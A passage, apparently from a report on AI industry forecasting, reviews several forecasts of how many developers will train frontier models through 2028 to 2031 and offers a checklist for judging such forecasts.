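Kumar and Manning come closer to forecasting the number of developers. In April 2025, they forecast about 15 new models a year near the top through 2028. The forecast depends on an assumed share of training compute for the largest run, which they treat as a measure of concentration. At most two developers can train at that scale if one run takes half of the total, and at most twenty can if it takes 5 percent. Because they assume the share, the forecast is weak evidence about whether developers will drop out.

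Dylan Patel forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will control most usable compute by the end of 2028, provided that other chip owners sell them enough. This forecast is easier to check. If forecasters can agree on what counts as usable, the answer to the second of the four questions will nearly settle whether he is right.

*Dream machine* (2026) predicts that by 2031 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google will no longer dominate as they did in May 2026, and that the market will look more like the cloud market of 2024. It describes this prediction as loosely held, and assumes that open models keep improving on one another and that licensed training data becomes a selling point. The cloud market is a strange comparison for a forecast of diffusion, because *Artificial Intelligence* puts three companies' combined share of it at 63 percent.

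### A checklist for judging a forecast

- Look for a quantity, a date and a probability. Without all three, the forecaster can claim success afterwards whatever happens.
- Find out whether the forecaster is counting models, developers or countries, and whether the threshold is fixed or relative.
- Check whether the benchmark still separates the leaders. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* finds that the top five models on the coding test SWE-bench were within 1.3 points of each other, but 26.4 points apart on the harder test HLE.
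- If the forecast extends a trend, make sure that the index, the denominator and the method stayed the same.
- Ask whether the data include unreleased systems. A shrinking public gap could mean that followers are catching up or that leaders are holding models back.
- A forecast of the lag should come with a forecast of how fast the leader will improve.
- Has the forecaster counted one cause twice, such as copying or a shared chip supplier?
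- Treat the similarity of the systems as a separate question from the number of developers.
- Consider who benefits if people believe the forecast, especially when the forecaster also controls the data.
- Ask what result by the end of next year would change the forecaster's mind. If there isn't one, the forecast probably doesn't depend on the evidence.
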